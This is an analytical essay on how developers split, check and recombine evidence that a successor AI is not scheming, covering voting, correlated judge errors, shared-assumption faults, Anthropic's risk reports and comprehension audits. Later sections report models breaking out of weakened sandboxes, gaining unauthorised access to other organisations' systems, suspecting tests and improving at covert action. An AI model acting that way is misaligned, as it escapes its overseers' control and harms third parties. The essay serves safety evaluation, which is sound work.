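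Another reader questioned whether experiments are as separate from conceptual thinking as the plan suggests. The reader had found two figures for how long nerve cells take to reabsorb certain chemicals after releasing them, about 1 millisecond and about 10. Repeating both experiments would have given the same two figures. The reader thought one figure depended on a false assumption about what the experiment measured. Carlsmith agreed that noticing this takes conceptual thinking, but said that once an AI had suggested the explanation, people could probably test it.

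If an agent says that a paper overlooks an important possibility, people can look into it. An agent's claim that the paper is fine is harder to check, because people have no similar way to confirm that nothing is missing. Carlsmith thinks developers face the same difficulty in getting good suggestions from AI in other sciences, and so have strong commercial reasons to work on it. But he applies this argument only to models that are not deliberately withholding what they know.

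In the detector example, Carlsmith's plan would help most with the second question and with the experiment on ten kinds of hidden objective. Agents could do much of that work, but somebody would still have to choose t. Carlsmith accepts that any safety case is partly conceptual, because people have to combine different kinds of evidence into an accurate estimate of risk. He is cautiously optimistic that they can do this for an AI researcher of human ability without major conceptual advances that nobody can test.

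Ought's *Prize for Alignment Research Tasks* (2022), a call for examples of research that an AI might help with, quotes a sharper disagreement about delegating alignment research to AI. Christiano wrote that getting good alignment research out of early AI systems is about as important as people doing the research themselves, and that it accounts for much of his optimism. Yudkowsky thinks that any system able to do the important part of this research is already dangerous, because the work requires so much power. He compared asking for a weak, safe system that could do it to asking for "nonwet water".

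If people could divide every important judgment among weak systems that each did something simple, Christiano's plan would not need any single system of the kind Yudkowsky fears. But if some judgments don't split, one worker has to understand the whole problem and may have to be very capable. Christiano and Yudkowsky would then still disagree about whether a system could be both capable enough to help and safe enough to use. Carlsmith and Leike think an AI as good as the best human researchers would be capable enough.

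Ought also noted that if AI could do the easy 70 per cent of alignment research but not help with the other 30 per cent, the remaining work would still limit overall progress. Even if the AI did its share instantly, the whole job would go only 1/0.3, or about 3.3, times faster. Developers might then have many finished experiments waiting for a few people to decide what the results mean.

### How to tell that a judgment is not splitting

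While building a tree, a team can look for signs of trouble, such as people needing the whole context to judge each part. To test for this, the team could give one group a single part and another group the same part with the rest of the material. If the second group often reaches a different verdict, the part can't be judged on its own. This test would have revealed the clues scattered through Ought's film reviews.

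Another sign that a judgment may not split is that people disagree as much after splitting it as they did before. Suppose several experts put t anywhere between 0.3 and 0.9. They build trees of sub-questions to find where they differ, but their final estimates cover the same range. The team could then copy one expert's answer to a single sub-question into another expert's tree and see whether their conclusions move closer together. If one sub-question accounts for most of the difference, it probably still contains the whole hard judgment. Even if the experts come to agree, they could all share the same mistake.

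The last sign is that one part is as hard as the original question. Words such as "relevant", "representative" and "in the ways that matter" can be a hint, because they often mean that the part still contains the original question. To test this properly, researchers would compare how often similar judges get the part and the whole right.

That comparison requires questions with known answers. Bowkis and colleagues suggest using questions that an expert can mark, as in sandwiching, and research finished too recently for a model to have learned the result in training. Both could supply good substitutes for the detector question. Researchers often find something in one model and later try it on another. In the trial by Wen and colleagues, for instance, an idea that had worked well on small models made little difference to Claude Sonnet 4. People who had not seen the later result could try to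 predict it from what was known beforehand.

Researchers could give some groups the whole question and others a tree with one, two or three levels, with the same total time for every group. In half of the groups with trees, each person would see only one piece, and in the other half everyone would see all the material. They would need roughly 330 predictions per group to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a rise in accuracy from 65 to 75 per cent. Alignment research may not yet have enough cases, so they would probably have to include results from other research on AI.

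If accuracy rose with each level even when people saw only their own piece, these judgments would split better than Wentworth expects. If it rose only when people saw everything, the tree would help a person organise their thoughts but wouldn't help divide the work. If it didn't rise at all, the team would do better to leave the question whole and improve how people judge it. Bowkis and colleagues mention choosing and training judges more carefully, and using the Delphi method, a structured way for experts to compare their opinions. They expect these measures to fall short on the hardest questions. Even so, a tree with one large leaf openly marked as doubtful would be less misleading than one that spread the same doubt across fifty small leaves.

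## Combining the checked pieces into one verdict

Even if people can judge every leaf, they still have to work back up the tree to combine their judgments into a single verdict on Agent N+1. Small errors build up along the way, and how much they matter depends on whether the checkers and the studies tend to go wrong together.

### How errors accumulate

Take a tree with 200 leaves that must all hold. If each check is right 99 per cent of the time and the errors are independent, the chance that all 200 checks are right is

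0.99²⁰⁰ ≈ 0.13, or 13 per cent.

People could give each leaf to three checkers and accept the majority verdict. The majority is wrong only if at least two of the three are wrong, which has a probability of

3 × 0.01² × 0.99 + 0.01³ ≈ 0.0003.

The chance that all 200 majority verdicts are right is then 0.9997²⁰⁰, or about 94 per cent.

Now suppose the three checkers make one error in ten together, perhaps because they all rely on the same misleading log. Each checker is still right 99 per cent of the time. But on 0.1 per cent of leaves all three are wrong at once, and each makes separate errors on another 0.9 per cent. The majority is wrong with a probability of about

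0.001 + 3 × 0.009² × 0.991 + 0.009³ ≈ 0.00124,

and the chance that all 200 verdicts are right falls to 0.99876²⁰⁰, or about 78 per cent. Extra checkers with the same weakness would help very little. Even if there were enough of them to outvote every separate error, the shared errors would still limit the chance to 0.999²⁰⁰, or about 82 per cent.

*Selective Verification in Multi-Agent Orchestration with Large Language Models* (2026) uses a similar model, in which nine workers vote and a hidden fault sometimes affects them all, and compares ways of passing the votes upwards. Suppose three team leads each collect three votes on a true leaf. All three workers in the first team are right, but only one is right in each of the other teams, so five of the nine are right overall. If the leads pass up only their majority verdicts, the wrong answer wins by two to one, but if they pass up the counts,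 the right answer wins by five to four. People combining verdicts in an alignment tree should therefore record how divided the checkers were as well as what they decided.

*Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* works backwards from the confidence a decision-maker wants. Its example is a fragment of a safety case with seven components that must all hold. To be 95 per cent confident in the fragment, people would need to be about 99.3 per cent confident in each component. With 200 components, they would need about 99.97 per cent confidence in each, which few people could justify for a fuzzy leaf.

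The paper tries two rules for combining the figures. One multiplies the probabilities, and the other adds up the doubts and subtracts the total from 1. The paper says both rules assume independence, but the second gives a valid lower limit however the errors are related. This limit can be too low to be useful. With illustrative figures, including 60 per cent for the weakest piece of evidence, multiplying gave the fragment 20 per cent confidence and adding up the doubts gave zero.

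Both rules also penalise thoroughness. If a team writes down a previously unstated assumption, the calculated confidence falls, even though the argument was just as doubtful before. Bloomfield and Rushby allow people to raise the figure by hand to compensate, but someone then has to decide by how much.

### A million steps without a mistake

The best evidence that voting can control the build-up of errors comes from *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues, 2025), which used the Towers of Hanoi puzzle. The player must move a stack of disks of different sizes from the first of three pegs to the third, one disk at a time, without ever putting a larger disk on a smaller one. With 20 disks, the shortest solution takes 2²⁰ − 1 = 1,048,575 moves. Language models that had tried to write out the whole solution had usually failed beyond five or six disks.

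Meyerson and colleagues gave each move to a separate call to a small model, GPT-4.1-mini. Each call received a strategy for the puzzle, the current positions of the disks and the previous move. It returned the next move and the new positions. The system threw away answers that were very long or wrongly formatted, because earlier trials had suggested that these often came from confused reasoning. It kept asking until one answer was three votes ahead of every other, and then passed the winning positions to the next call.

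If the model gives the right answer with probability p, and otherwise always gives the same wrong one, the right answer wins with probability

1 / (1 + ((1 − p)/p)ᵏ),

where k is the lead required. If p is 0.999 and k is 3, a step goes wrong about once in a billion times, so a run of a million steps succeeds about 99.9 per cent of the time. Without voting, the run would almost certainly fail. If p is only 0.99, a lead of three gives the run about a 34 per cent chance, but a lead of four raises this to about 99 per cent. The lead needed grows only with the logarithm of the number of steps, so even a very long task needs few extra votes per step.

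The system completed the puzzle without error. Voting worked because each step had one right answer, the model usually found it, and a program could count matching answers. Meyerson and colleagues state the main condition, which is that the model must be likely to give a correct answer and no wrong answer may be more likely.

When this condition fails, voting makes errors more likely. If the model is right 40 per cent of the time and otherwise always gives the same wrong answer, the wrong answer wins 77 per cent of the time when a lead of three votes is required and 98 per cent of the time when a lead of ten is required. *DIANOIA* (2026), a study of reasoning by groups of agents, notes that correct answers to a coding problem may split the vote, because many different programs can solve it. On one set of programming problems, voting among five samples raised accuracy by only 2 points.

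The researchers also had advantages that people assessing a successor would not have. They supplied the strategy, so no agent had to work out how to split the problem. They knew the right answer to every step, so they could estimate p before the full run. They could also check whether errors coincided, and in two trial runs on the same 10,000 steps, no step had an error in both runs.

The full run still showed some shared errors. One step needed 18 rounds of voting, and the first two answers to a step were both wrong more often than they would be if errors were independent. Discarding suspicious answers reduced this problem. In a preliminary extension, agents also proposed ways to split a problem and voted on them. The researchers call the results on multiplying large numbers promising, although multiplication also has a known answer.

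*On the Reliability of Networks of AI Agents* (2026) treats the million-step run as an example of local cross-checking, and says its theory does not cover general debate, where messages can be persuasive and confidently wrong. In the puzzle, an agent passed on only a move and a set of positions, so it could not persuade the next agent to make a mistake, which removes Wentworth's worry about persuasive messages.

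Agents could vote on leaf C2, "results from model organisms apply to Agent N+1", but a large majority might show only that the model tends to answer yes. Repeated checks could be much more useful for a leaf such as A2, "the model that was tested is the one to be deployed".

### Using different models as checkers

An obvious response is to ask several different models. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, tested this with nine models from seven families, including GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.5. In the main test, the models judged whether one sentence followed from another, contradicted it or did neither. The answer chosen by most of 100 people counted as correct.

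Kohli measured how far the models' errors coincided and used an old formula from survey research to work out how many independent judges the panel was worth:

k / (1 + (k − 1)r) = 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391) ≈ 2.2,

where k is the number of judges and r is the average correlation between the errors of two judges. As k grows, the result approaches 1/r, so even an enormous panel with the same correlation would be worth only about 2.6 judges. When all nine models agreed, they were right 90.9 per cent of the time. By Kohli's calculation, nine independent judges would have been right 99.99 per cent of the time. Cleverer ways of weighting the votes closed at most 11 per cent of the gap between the panel's accuracy and that of independent judges.

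Some of these sentences were ambiguous, so a model that disagreed with most people was not always clearly wrong. But other studies have found the same pattern on different tasks. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that on one large set of tests, when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60 per cent of the time on average. The more accurate the models were, the more their errors tended to agree. In *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026), models made rough numerical estimates and tended to err on the same questions in the same direction. Models from different families shared about as much error as models from the same family.

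Newer models still have this problem. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, had GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 pick the better of two answers. Each was right 91 to 93 per cent of the time, but they made the same error 7.7 times as often as independent judges would. By the formula above, the three were equivalent to about 1.4 independent judges. They come from different companies, so an assessment team can't assume that a model from a second company will give an independent opinion.

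### Ten studies with a shared weakness

Studies can share weaknesses too. Bowkis and colleagues imagine that Agent N has written ten papers, each giving evidence that Agent N+1 is not scheming. If people treat the papers as independent, the risk looks very low. But all ten might rely on the persona selection model, a theory about why AI assistants might behave like humans. If the theory is wrong, all ten could mislead people in the same way, even if every experiment was done correctly.

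Bowkis and colleagues describe three sources of such connections. The first is the agents, which may share parameters and training data. Agents trained with the same reward model will also have picked up its biases. The second is the human reviewers, who may overlook the same kinds of mistake. The third is the research process, because papers often share methods, assumptions and concepts.

Numbers show how much this can matter. Suppose that before seeing the studies, people think the odds are 4 to 1 that Agent N+1 is not scheming, which means a 20 per cent chance that it is. An honest system passes each study with probability 0.9, and a scheming one with probability 0.3. Each pass is therefore three times likelier if the system is not scheming. If Agent N+1 passes all ten and the studies are independent, the odds become

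4 × 3¹⁰ = 236,196 to 1.

Now suppose there is a 5 per cent chance that an assumption behind all ten studies is false. It might be the assumption that Agent N+1 can't recognise tests of this kind. If it is false, a scheming system passes each study as easily as an honest one. The chance that a scheming system passes all ten is then

0.95 × 0.3¹⁰ + 0.05 × 0.9¹⁰ ≈ 0.01744.

For an honest system the chance is 0.9¹⁰, or about 0.34868. This is about 20 times the chance for a scheming system, so the odds against scheming become only 4 × 20, or 80 to 1. The chance of scheming is then roughly 1.2 per cent, compared with about 4 in a million in the calculation that assumed independence.

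| Studies passed | Odds against scheming if independent | Odds with a 5 per cent chance of a shared fault |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 12 to 1 | 11 to 1 |
| 3 | 108 to 1 | 47 to 1 |
| 5 | 972 to 1 | 74 to 1 |
| 10 | 236,196 to 1 | 80 to 1 |
| 20 | about 14 billion to 1 | 80 to 1 |

For n studies, the prior odds rise by a factor of

1 / (0.95/3ⁿ + 0.05).

This can never exceed 1/0.05, or 20, however many studies the agents add. If people could instead show that the assumption had only a 1 per cent chance of being false, the ten studies they already had would give odds of about 400 to 1. After the first few passes, effort is therefore much better spent on testing the assumption than on further studies that depend on it.

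The odds can also change suddenly. Bowkis and colleagues give the example of gradient hacking, in which a model manipulates its own training. If people discovered that Agent N+1 could do this, every paper that had ruled it out would fail at once. In the calculation above, learning that the shared assumption was false would cut the odds of 80 to 1 back to the original 4 to 1.

The same mathematics applies to witnesses. *Too good to be true* (Gunn, Chapeau-Blondeau and colleagues, 2016) studies police line-ups with a small chance of a bias that pushes every witness towards the suspect. If 1 per cent of line-ups are biased in this way, and the suspect is initially as likely to be innocent as guilty, no number of unanimous witnesses can raise the probability of guilt to 95 per cent. Beyond a certain point, more agreement lowers that probability. Witnesses in a fair line-up often fail to pick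 out a guilty person, so a long run of agreement suggests that the line-up was biased.

A perfect record should sometimes worry an alignment team. If honest systems fail one study in ten and Agent N+1 passes a hundred in a row, the team should suspect that the studies are flawed.

The 5 per cent figure is invented, and nobody has a good estimate for alignment research, but some allowance for hidden faults is hard to avoid. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, point out that when a report puts the chance of a catastrophe at one in a billion, that figure holds only if the report's argument is sound. Suppose there is a one in a thousand chance that the argument is flawed, and a one in a thousand chance of catastrophe if it is. The overall chance is then about one in a million, a thousand times the report's figure. They cite an estimate that journals would retract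 between 0.1 and 1 per cent of papers if all papers received as much scrutiny as those in top journals. Many serious mistakes never lead to a retraction, so the true rate of flawed arguments is probably higher. Anyone who gave odds of 236,000 to 1 would need extraordinary grounds for believing that their reasoning was sound.

### Drawing the connections

People could try to include the connections in the calculation by using a Bayesian belief network, a diagram in which each claim is a point with a table of probabilities and arrows run from claims to whatever they influence. In the example, arrows would run from "Agent N+1 is scheming" and "the shared assumption holds" to each of the ten studies. People would have to supply the 20 per cent, the 5 per cent and the chance of passing a study in each of four situations. A program could then calculate the odds of 80 to 1.

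Safety engineers have already tried this. *A Model for Safety Case Confidence Assessment* (2015) proposes using such networks to carry confidence from the leaves of a safety case to its main claim. Bowkis and colleagues suggest that the method might help with alignment and cite Bloomfield and Rushby, who mostly mention the networks when discussing other people's work but multiply the probabilities in their own method. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* says that networks can represent connections and differences in importance that multiplication ignores, but need more information and are harder for decision-makers to follow.

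If a claim depends on ten others that can each be true or false, its full table has 2¹⁰, or 1,024, rows. Formulas can fill in most of the table, but only by making further assumptions about how the ten claims interact.

Studies may also be connected as a group even when every pair of them looks unconnected. For example, tossing two fair coins produces three facts: how the first coin landed, how the second landed, and whether they match. Any two of these facts are independent, but together they determine the third. Someone checking a hundred papers two at a time could miss this kind of connection.

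The greater difficulty, as with missing parts, is that a network includes only the connections people have thought of. If nobody adds the shared assumption, the program will calculate odds of 236,196 to 1 and the diagram will look complete. A team can add a point for "some other shared fault", but its probability would then limit the final odds, and nobody would know what figure to use. At 1 per cent the final odds would be about 400 to 1, and at 20 per cent they would be 20 to 1.

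A network still shows people which guesses matter. A reviewer who sees that the whole verdict depends on one figure of 5 per cent knows to question that figure. Bowkis and colleagues also propose testing whether agents can predict sets of related events. Where the outcomes are known, this would show how well the agents combine connected evidence.

### Choosing evidence that fails separately

A team can also look for studies with different weaknesses. Ord and colleagues note that a second argument reduces the doubt left by the first if the two are independent. Suppose five of the ten studies depend on Agent N+1 not recognising tests, and the other five depend instead on a method for reading its internal activity. Each assumption has a separate 5 per cent chance of being false. Each group of five then multiplies the odds by about 18.5, and together they give

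4 × 18.5 × 18.5 ≈ 1,400 to 1.

That is about 17 times better than before, with the same number of studies. But both groups may depend on a shared assumption, such as that nobody has tampered with the records. If there is a 1 per cent chance that someone has, and tampering would let a scheming system pass everything an honest one would, the odds fall to about 310 to 1.

The panel of models from three companies showed that having different makers is poor evidence that judges are independent. Hossain and colleagues achieved more independence by mixing models of different ability. Six leading models were worth 1.9 independent judges, and adding five weaker ones raised this to 3.8. However, greater independence helps only if the additional judges are good enough. On the same questions, the mixed panel's majority vote was right 91.5 per cent of the time, compared with 93.3 per cent for the three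 leading models on their own.

Hossain and colleagues recommend using a small set of questions with trusted answers to find out which judges fail together. They also warn against relying on the average correlation. If one group of judges has a weakness that the rest don't share, the average can fall while the majority verdict becomes less reliable.

For successor AIs, people could plant known faults in test models and see which studies miss the same ones. This would reveal some weaknesses that the studies share, but provide little evidence about faults that only a more capable system could have.

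### Replacing many studies with a few

People have fewer connections to work out when there is less evidence. In the simplest case, one experiment would settle whether Agent N+1 is scheming, leaving nothing to combine. At the other extreme, people would have to weigh every piece of evidence together. They could move towards the simple case by asking an agent to pick the most important papers, but Bowkis and colleagues point out that people would then have to trust the agent's choice. The agent might leave out the one paper that casts doubt on the others.

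Bowkis and colleagues suggest another approach, which they call compactification. From time to time, an agent would produce a few new studies designed to capture what a large body of research had found. A second agent would see only these studies and try to predict the conclusions of the original papers. The new studies would score higher when its predictions were better, and developers could train agents to raise this score. Human reviewers would then have only a few studies to check closely. The proposal is an idea for future research, with no experimental results yet.

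The score rewards agreement with the original papers even when they are wrong. If 500 papers all wrongly assume that Agent N+1 can't recognise tests, the second agent could predict their conclusions perfectly from a condensed version that contains the same mistake. The two agents might also share so much background that the second could fill gaps a human reader would not notice. Developers could reduce this problem by having a different model, or a person, make the predictions. They could also score the new studies partly on results from later experiments that used other methods.

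Condensing the research could still make a shared fault easier to find. Suppose one very informative study replaces the ten, and a scheming system would pass it with probability 0.01 instead of 0.3. An honest system passes with probability 0.9, and there is still a 5 per cent chance that a false assumption lets a scheming system pass as easily as an honest one. One pass then gives odds of about 66 to 1 that the system is honest, close to the 80 to 1 from ten ordinary studies. The reviewers have only one experiment to understand, so they can spend far more time trying to show that its assumption is false.

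## Deciding whether the work is done: how developers sign off a new model

AI companies already have to reach an overall verdict whenever they release a model. Anthropic publishes much of its reasoning, so its recent releases show how one company does this. Its *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, contains its main argument and concentrates on Claude Mythos 5 and an unreleased system called Model 2. Anthropic concluded that the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment was low. It gave the same rating to Claude Opus 5.5 in September and to Claude Mythos 5.2 in November.

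As in the safety case based on debate, this claim is narrower than "aligned", and a model that sometimes misbehaves can still meet it.

### Eight claims about misalignment

Anthropic's argument has eight claims, some of which it splits further.

| Claim, in plain words | What it does in the argument |
|---|---|
| 1. The models probably can't do much in secret | Makes a clean record count as evidence |
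| 2. Known faults are unlikely to do great harm | Covers misbehaviour that people have already seen |
| 3. Severe hidden faults that affect most of a model's behaviour are very unlikely | Covers the worst case |
| 4. Severe hidden faults that appear only in some situations are unlikely to do great harm | Covers faults that tests could easily miss |
| 5. Safeguards would probably prevent a catastrophe from the faults in claims 2 and 4 | Adds a second line of defence |
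| 6. Safeguards would be somewhat likely to prevent one from the faults in claim 3 | Adds a weaker second line of defence |
| 7. The analysis of threats is good enough | Serves as the sufficiency claim |
| 8. The risk that someone deliberately makes a model misaligned is low | Covers faults that don't arise by accident |

Claim 7 matters because the analysis is built around eight routes to catastrophe, such as sabotaging safety research or planting hidden flaws in code to help a later model. The claim would be false if there were a dangerous route outside these eight.

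AI systems do much of the checking. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Opus 5.5* (2026) describes an automated audit with thousands of simulated scenarios as the company's most comprehensive alignment test. Automated monitors also examine how models behave when staff use them, and Claude reviewed the August risk assessment.

Outside organisations test the models too. METR, which measures what AI systems can do, and Frontier Design, another evaluator, tested Opus 5.5 before its release. Both evaluators also tested the model behind Mythos 5.2, as did the UK's AI Security Institute, according to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026).

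Testing a model is different from checking the argument that it is safe. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz notes in *Anthropic Risk Report* that Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, part of the company's governance, could have requested an external review of the August report but had not.

Mowshowitz's *Claude Opus 4.6* also describes who took part in the February 2026 decision. One team tested for dangerous capabilities, a second criticised its work, and the result went to the Responsible Scaling Officer. The chief executive then made the decision.

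### From eight claims to one word

The risk from each kind of fault is roughly

chance that the fault exists × harm it would do × chance that safeguards fail.

Known faults certainly exist, so the argument about them depends on the other two terms. For hidden faults that affect most of a model's behaviour, the argument depends mainly on the first term, how likely the faults are to exist, because Anthropic claims only that safeguards are "somewhat likely" to work.

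Anthropic thinks such faults are very unlikely, and gives four reasons. Its experience with earlier models and the results of its alignment tests each suggest that the faults are "unlikely". Its experience with training processes designed to produce misalignment and its study of the training these models received each suggest that they are "somewhat unlikely".

Four moderately strong reasons can together support a strong conclusion if they fail independently. But the arguments from earlier models and from the alignment tests both depend on claim 1, because a model that could hide its faults would look harmless in use and in tests. Somebody therefore has to judge how strongly the four reasons support the conclusion together, which can't be done by checking each one separately.

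A developer can also carry the rating over from one model to the next. In July, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 compared the model with Claude Fable 5, which the company had rated as a very low alignment risk. Anthropic argued that Opus 5 was no more capable overall and showed no new worrying signs. Reusing the earlier rating saves work, but any doubt about Fable 5 then applies to Opus 5 as well.

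In its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5.1, dated 1 September, Anthropic rated the risk "low rather than very low" because incidents in its cybersecurity evaluations had made it less certain. Three weeks later, its *System Card* (2026) for Opus 5.5 kept the "low" rating and referred readers to the August report.

In those incidents, Claude models had gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems. Anthropic had used an AI agent to search roughly 141,000 transcripts and disclosed three incidents in July. The search missed a set of transcripts in which the model also had internet access. In August, while gathering files for METR, staff found these transcripts, which included a fourth incident.

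It is a clear yes-or-no question whether a search has covered every transcript in which a model could reach the internet, but a search can still miss some, as this one did. The fourth incident dated from January and involved an early version of Claude Opus 4.6. Anthropic didn't know about the incident when it argued in its February risk report on that model that the risk of sabotage was "very low but not negligible". It might have reached the same rating if it had known.

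### Where the judgment comes in

Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, thinks that Anthropic's risk ratings are ultimately "a function of vibes". He says the company gathers a lot of data and then decides whether the overall picture has changed enough to matter. He thinks this usually leads to good decisions, and he tentatively agrees that the misalignment risk of Mythos 5.2 is low, but he complains that readers can't tell which result would have changed the decision.

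Anthropic had hoped to rely less on this sort of judgment. In its February report, it said it had promised such reports "so as not to rely on difficult and subjective assessments" of capabilities. But when its tests could no longer rule out a higher risk level for automated research, it went ahead based partly on a staff survey. Bowkis and colleagues point out that such a survey can act as an implicit overall safety assessment. Respondents combine the evidence in their heads, so nobody can check their reasoning.

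Setting a number in advance helps, but developers still have to use judgment. For Opus 5.5, Anthropic checked whether AI had caused a sustained doubling in its pace of development. Shortly before the release of Mythos 5.2, METR estimated that AI was speeding up research at Anthropic by a factor of about 1.9, and possibly as much as 3. Anthropic decided that the new model did not cross its threshold for automated research, and Mowshowitz disagreed. When an estimate's range of uncertainty includes the threshold, people have to decide whether to act as if it has been crossed.

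### When the model suspects a test

One set of results for Mythos 5.2 looks very encouraging. Anthropic gave its models more than 1,800 tasks in a deliberately weakened sandbox, an environment meant to isolate a model from other systems. The models could solve most of the tasks only by breaking out. Help Net Security reports how often each model used credentials or files from outside the sandbox.

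| Model | Share of scenarios |
|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 39 per cent |
| Mythos 5.1 | 21 per cent |
| Sonnet 5.5 | 5.1 per cent |
| Opus 5.5 | 3.3 per cent |
| Mythos 5.2 | 3.1 per cent |

But Mythos 5.2 also expressed suspicion that it was being evaluated more often than earlier recent models did, and Anthropic says this makes its behaviour in real use harder to predict. Suppose the model suspected a test in a share s of the scenarios and never broke out in those. Its rate in the other scenarios would then be

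3.1 per cent / (1 − s).

The rate would be 6.2 per cent if s were 50 per cent, and 31 per cent if s were 90 per cent. The second rate is worse than the overall figure for Mythos 5.1. These values of s are invented, and suspicion may not have changed the model's behaviour. The person signing off needs separate results for scenarios where the model showed suspicion and scenarios where it didn't, although a model can suspect a test without mentioning it.

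Claim 1 is also getting harder to support. In its April assessment of Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic said it did not believe the model could deceive well enough to invalidate the company's evidence. The Macedonian news site Denar.mk, in *Anthropic шокираше*, quotes the company's card for Mythos 5.2 in translation. According to this account, the new model was better than earlier ones at covert action in several tests, especially when overseers could not see its reasoning. Anthropic still considered the model's absolute scores low enough to support arguments that depend on catching harmful actions.

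That may well be right for Mythos 5.2. But if scores keep rising, a later model will score high enough that a clean record no longer means much. Developers should decide how high that is before they see the next model's results, because they will be tempted to call each small increase acceptable.

### One failed part can stop a release

Suppose a developer is about to release a model, and internal tests show that it doesn't reliably stay within its authorised limits. The model passes every other test.

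The developer can stop this release without defining "aligned". If a model must stay within its authority to be safe, one clear failure to do so is enough to reject it, however well it does on everything else. Splitting the question works best for rejecting a model, because approving one requires every necessary part to hold and the parts together to be enough.

Sign-off is harder after the developer has tried to fix the fault. If the developer retrains the model until it passes the same test, the model may have learned either to respect its limits or only to recognise that test. A second team should therefore prepare new tests that the people doing the retraining never see.

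A company that holds back a release can still use the model internally. Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield (2026), in *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research*, point out that recent incidents at OpenAI and Anthropic involved models that were not publicly deployed. Even before its own release, a successor that helps with research can influence the next system, so people have to sign off its internal use too.

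### Whether people still understand what they approve

Sign-off means little if the person giving it doesn't understand the work. Anthropic has reported that Claude "leads" 26 per cent of the company's research and development. Bodkin and colleagues note that the definition of "leads" requires a person to supervise and approve this work, but not to understand it. They also quote the OpenAI researcher Daniel Selsam, who wrote that he barely looks at raw code anymore.

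For broader evidence, the researchers studied open-source AI projects on GitHub, a website where programmers share code. Programmers submit each change as a "pull request", which others can review before it is added to the project. The study covered 224 organisations and between 54,000 and 162,000 accepted pull requests per quarter. It compared the first quarter of 2024, when their methods detected no AI use, with the three quarters up to June 2026.

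By the end, at least 17 per cent of pull requests showed traces of AI use. A second person consistently reviewed about 80 per cent of changes with no detected AI use. The share was typically about 8 percentage points lower for changes made with AI, but weighting the results by contributor removed that gap. For accounts that submitted very large numbers of changes, usually through automation, the share reviewed fell from about 50 per cent in 2024 to below 30 per cent, although it was around 40 per cent among projects that were active throughout.

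The clearest change was a drop in review comments per thousand lines of code, to 36 per cent of the 2024 level for changes made with AI and 46 per cent for the rest. Over the same period, the typical regular contributor submitted 2.83 times as much code. If reviewers had written the same total number of comments on that much more code, the rate per line would have fallen to about 35 per cent of its earlier level. The comparison is rough because the figures cover different groups, but it suggests that reviewers may be working as hard as before on far more code.

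Fewer comments don't prove that reviewers understand less. They may have less to say about tidy code, or they may ask an AI their questions instead of posting them. Bodkin and colleagues treat the figures only as a warning sign. They also acknowledge that open-source projects differ from research inside AI companies, for which nobody has published comparable data.

Bodkin and colleagues say there is "no documented case" of frontier developers using scalable oversight protocols in production. These protocols, which include debate and recursive reward modelling, are meant to help people keep up with the models they oversee. Companies may use them without saying so, but outsiders have no record of how well they work when a real release depends on them.

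### Asking people to explain their work

Bodkin and colleagues propose comprehension audits, in which independent experts question the people responsible for a piece of research. The auditors choose an experiment, a change to the training method or some other important contribution and study it in advance. The team gets short notice of the meeting, which lasts perhaps 90 minutes and resembles a thesis defence. Team members can use AI to find and display their work but not to answer questions.

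At least one person on the team must be able to explain each important aspect. The auditors expect a thorough understanding of the design, the code and the research process, and good familiarity with the results. They don't expect anyone to explain a neural network's behavior beyond what experts generally know.

If the team fails, the company must pause any release that depends on the work, including internal use, until the team fixes the problem. The team can appeal, but the pause stays in force during the appeal. After repeated failures, the company would have to withdraw affected releases and suspend the team's authority to release anything.

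If a share f of contributions would fail, the chance that n random audits find at least one failure is

1 − (1 − f)ⁿ.

If f, the share of contributions that are badly misunderstood, is 25 per cent, 17 random audits have about a 99 per cent chance of finding at least one. If f is 5 per cent, auditors need 90 audits for the same chance. Random audits are therefore good at detecting a general loss of understanding, but they can easily miss a single dangerous exception. If only one contribution in 1,000 were badly misunderstood, 17 audits would have a 1.7 per cent chance of picking it. Auditors would do better if they also selected work that looks risky.

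Nobody has tried these audits at a frontier developer. Bodkin and colleagues suggest a three-month pilot in which two full-time auditors carry out at least 22 audits. They estimate that it would take about 1,000 hours of auditors' time and 150 hours of company staff time, not counting the time to train the auditors and give them access. That is about 45 auditor hours per audit. Paying for those hours would be a small expense for a company that spends billions of dollars on AI, but there are few qualified auditors.

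Bodkin and colleagues answer several objections. Auditors who depend on a company for money or access may hesitate to fail it, so ideally the company would not choose them. Staff might cram before the meeting, so the notice is short and the auditors look for evidence that people understood the work when they approved it. Companies might blame individuals for a failure caused by pressure to work faster, so the rules forbid disciplinary action. A company racing its competitors could still weaken the audits later, and Bodkin and colleagues think legal requirements would be the strongest protection.

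A more serious limit for alignment is that, under their grading rules, "errors of scientific judgment are not comprehension failures". A team could explain an experiment perfectly, draw the wrong conclusion about Agent N+1 and still pass. The rules also excuse people from explaining the root causes of a model's behaviour, which are often the subject of a fuzzy leaf. An audit can show that people understand what they did, but someone else has to ask whether the work supports the conclusion.

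### A checklist for the person who signs

The person who signs can't check everything, but can decide what to ask for and what will stop the release before any results arrive.

| Part of the argument | What to see | What should stop the release |
|---|---|---|
| Leaves | The original records for a random sample, evidence that the records are complete, and a person who can explain each sampled result without AI help | A necessary leaf is false, or nobody can show that the records are complete |
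| Sufficiency claims | A written reason why the parts are enough at each step, and a separate team's best attempt to show that they are not | The second team finds a credible way for every part to hold while the conclusion is false, and nobody can answer it |
| Fuzzy judgments | Each expert's estimate from before the group discussion, the experts' record on similar questions with known answers, and results split by whether the model seemed to suspect a test | The release would be unacceptable on the estimate of a well-informed expert whose objection nobody has answered |
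| Recombination | The full route from the parts to the final rating, a list of shared assumptions, and the rating that would follow if each assumption were false | An untested assumption holds up the whole rating, or nobody can name a result that would have changed it |

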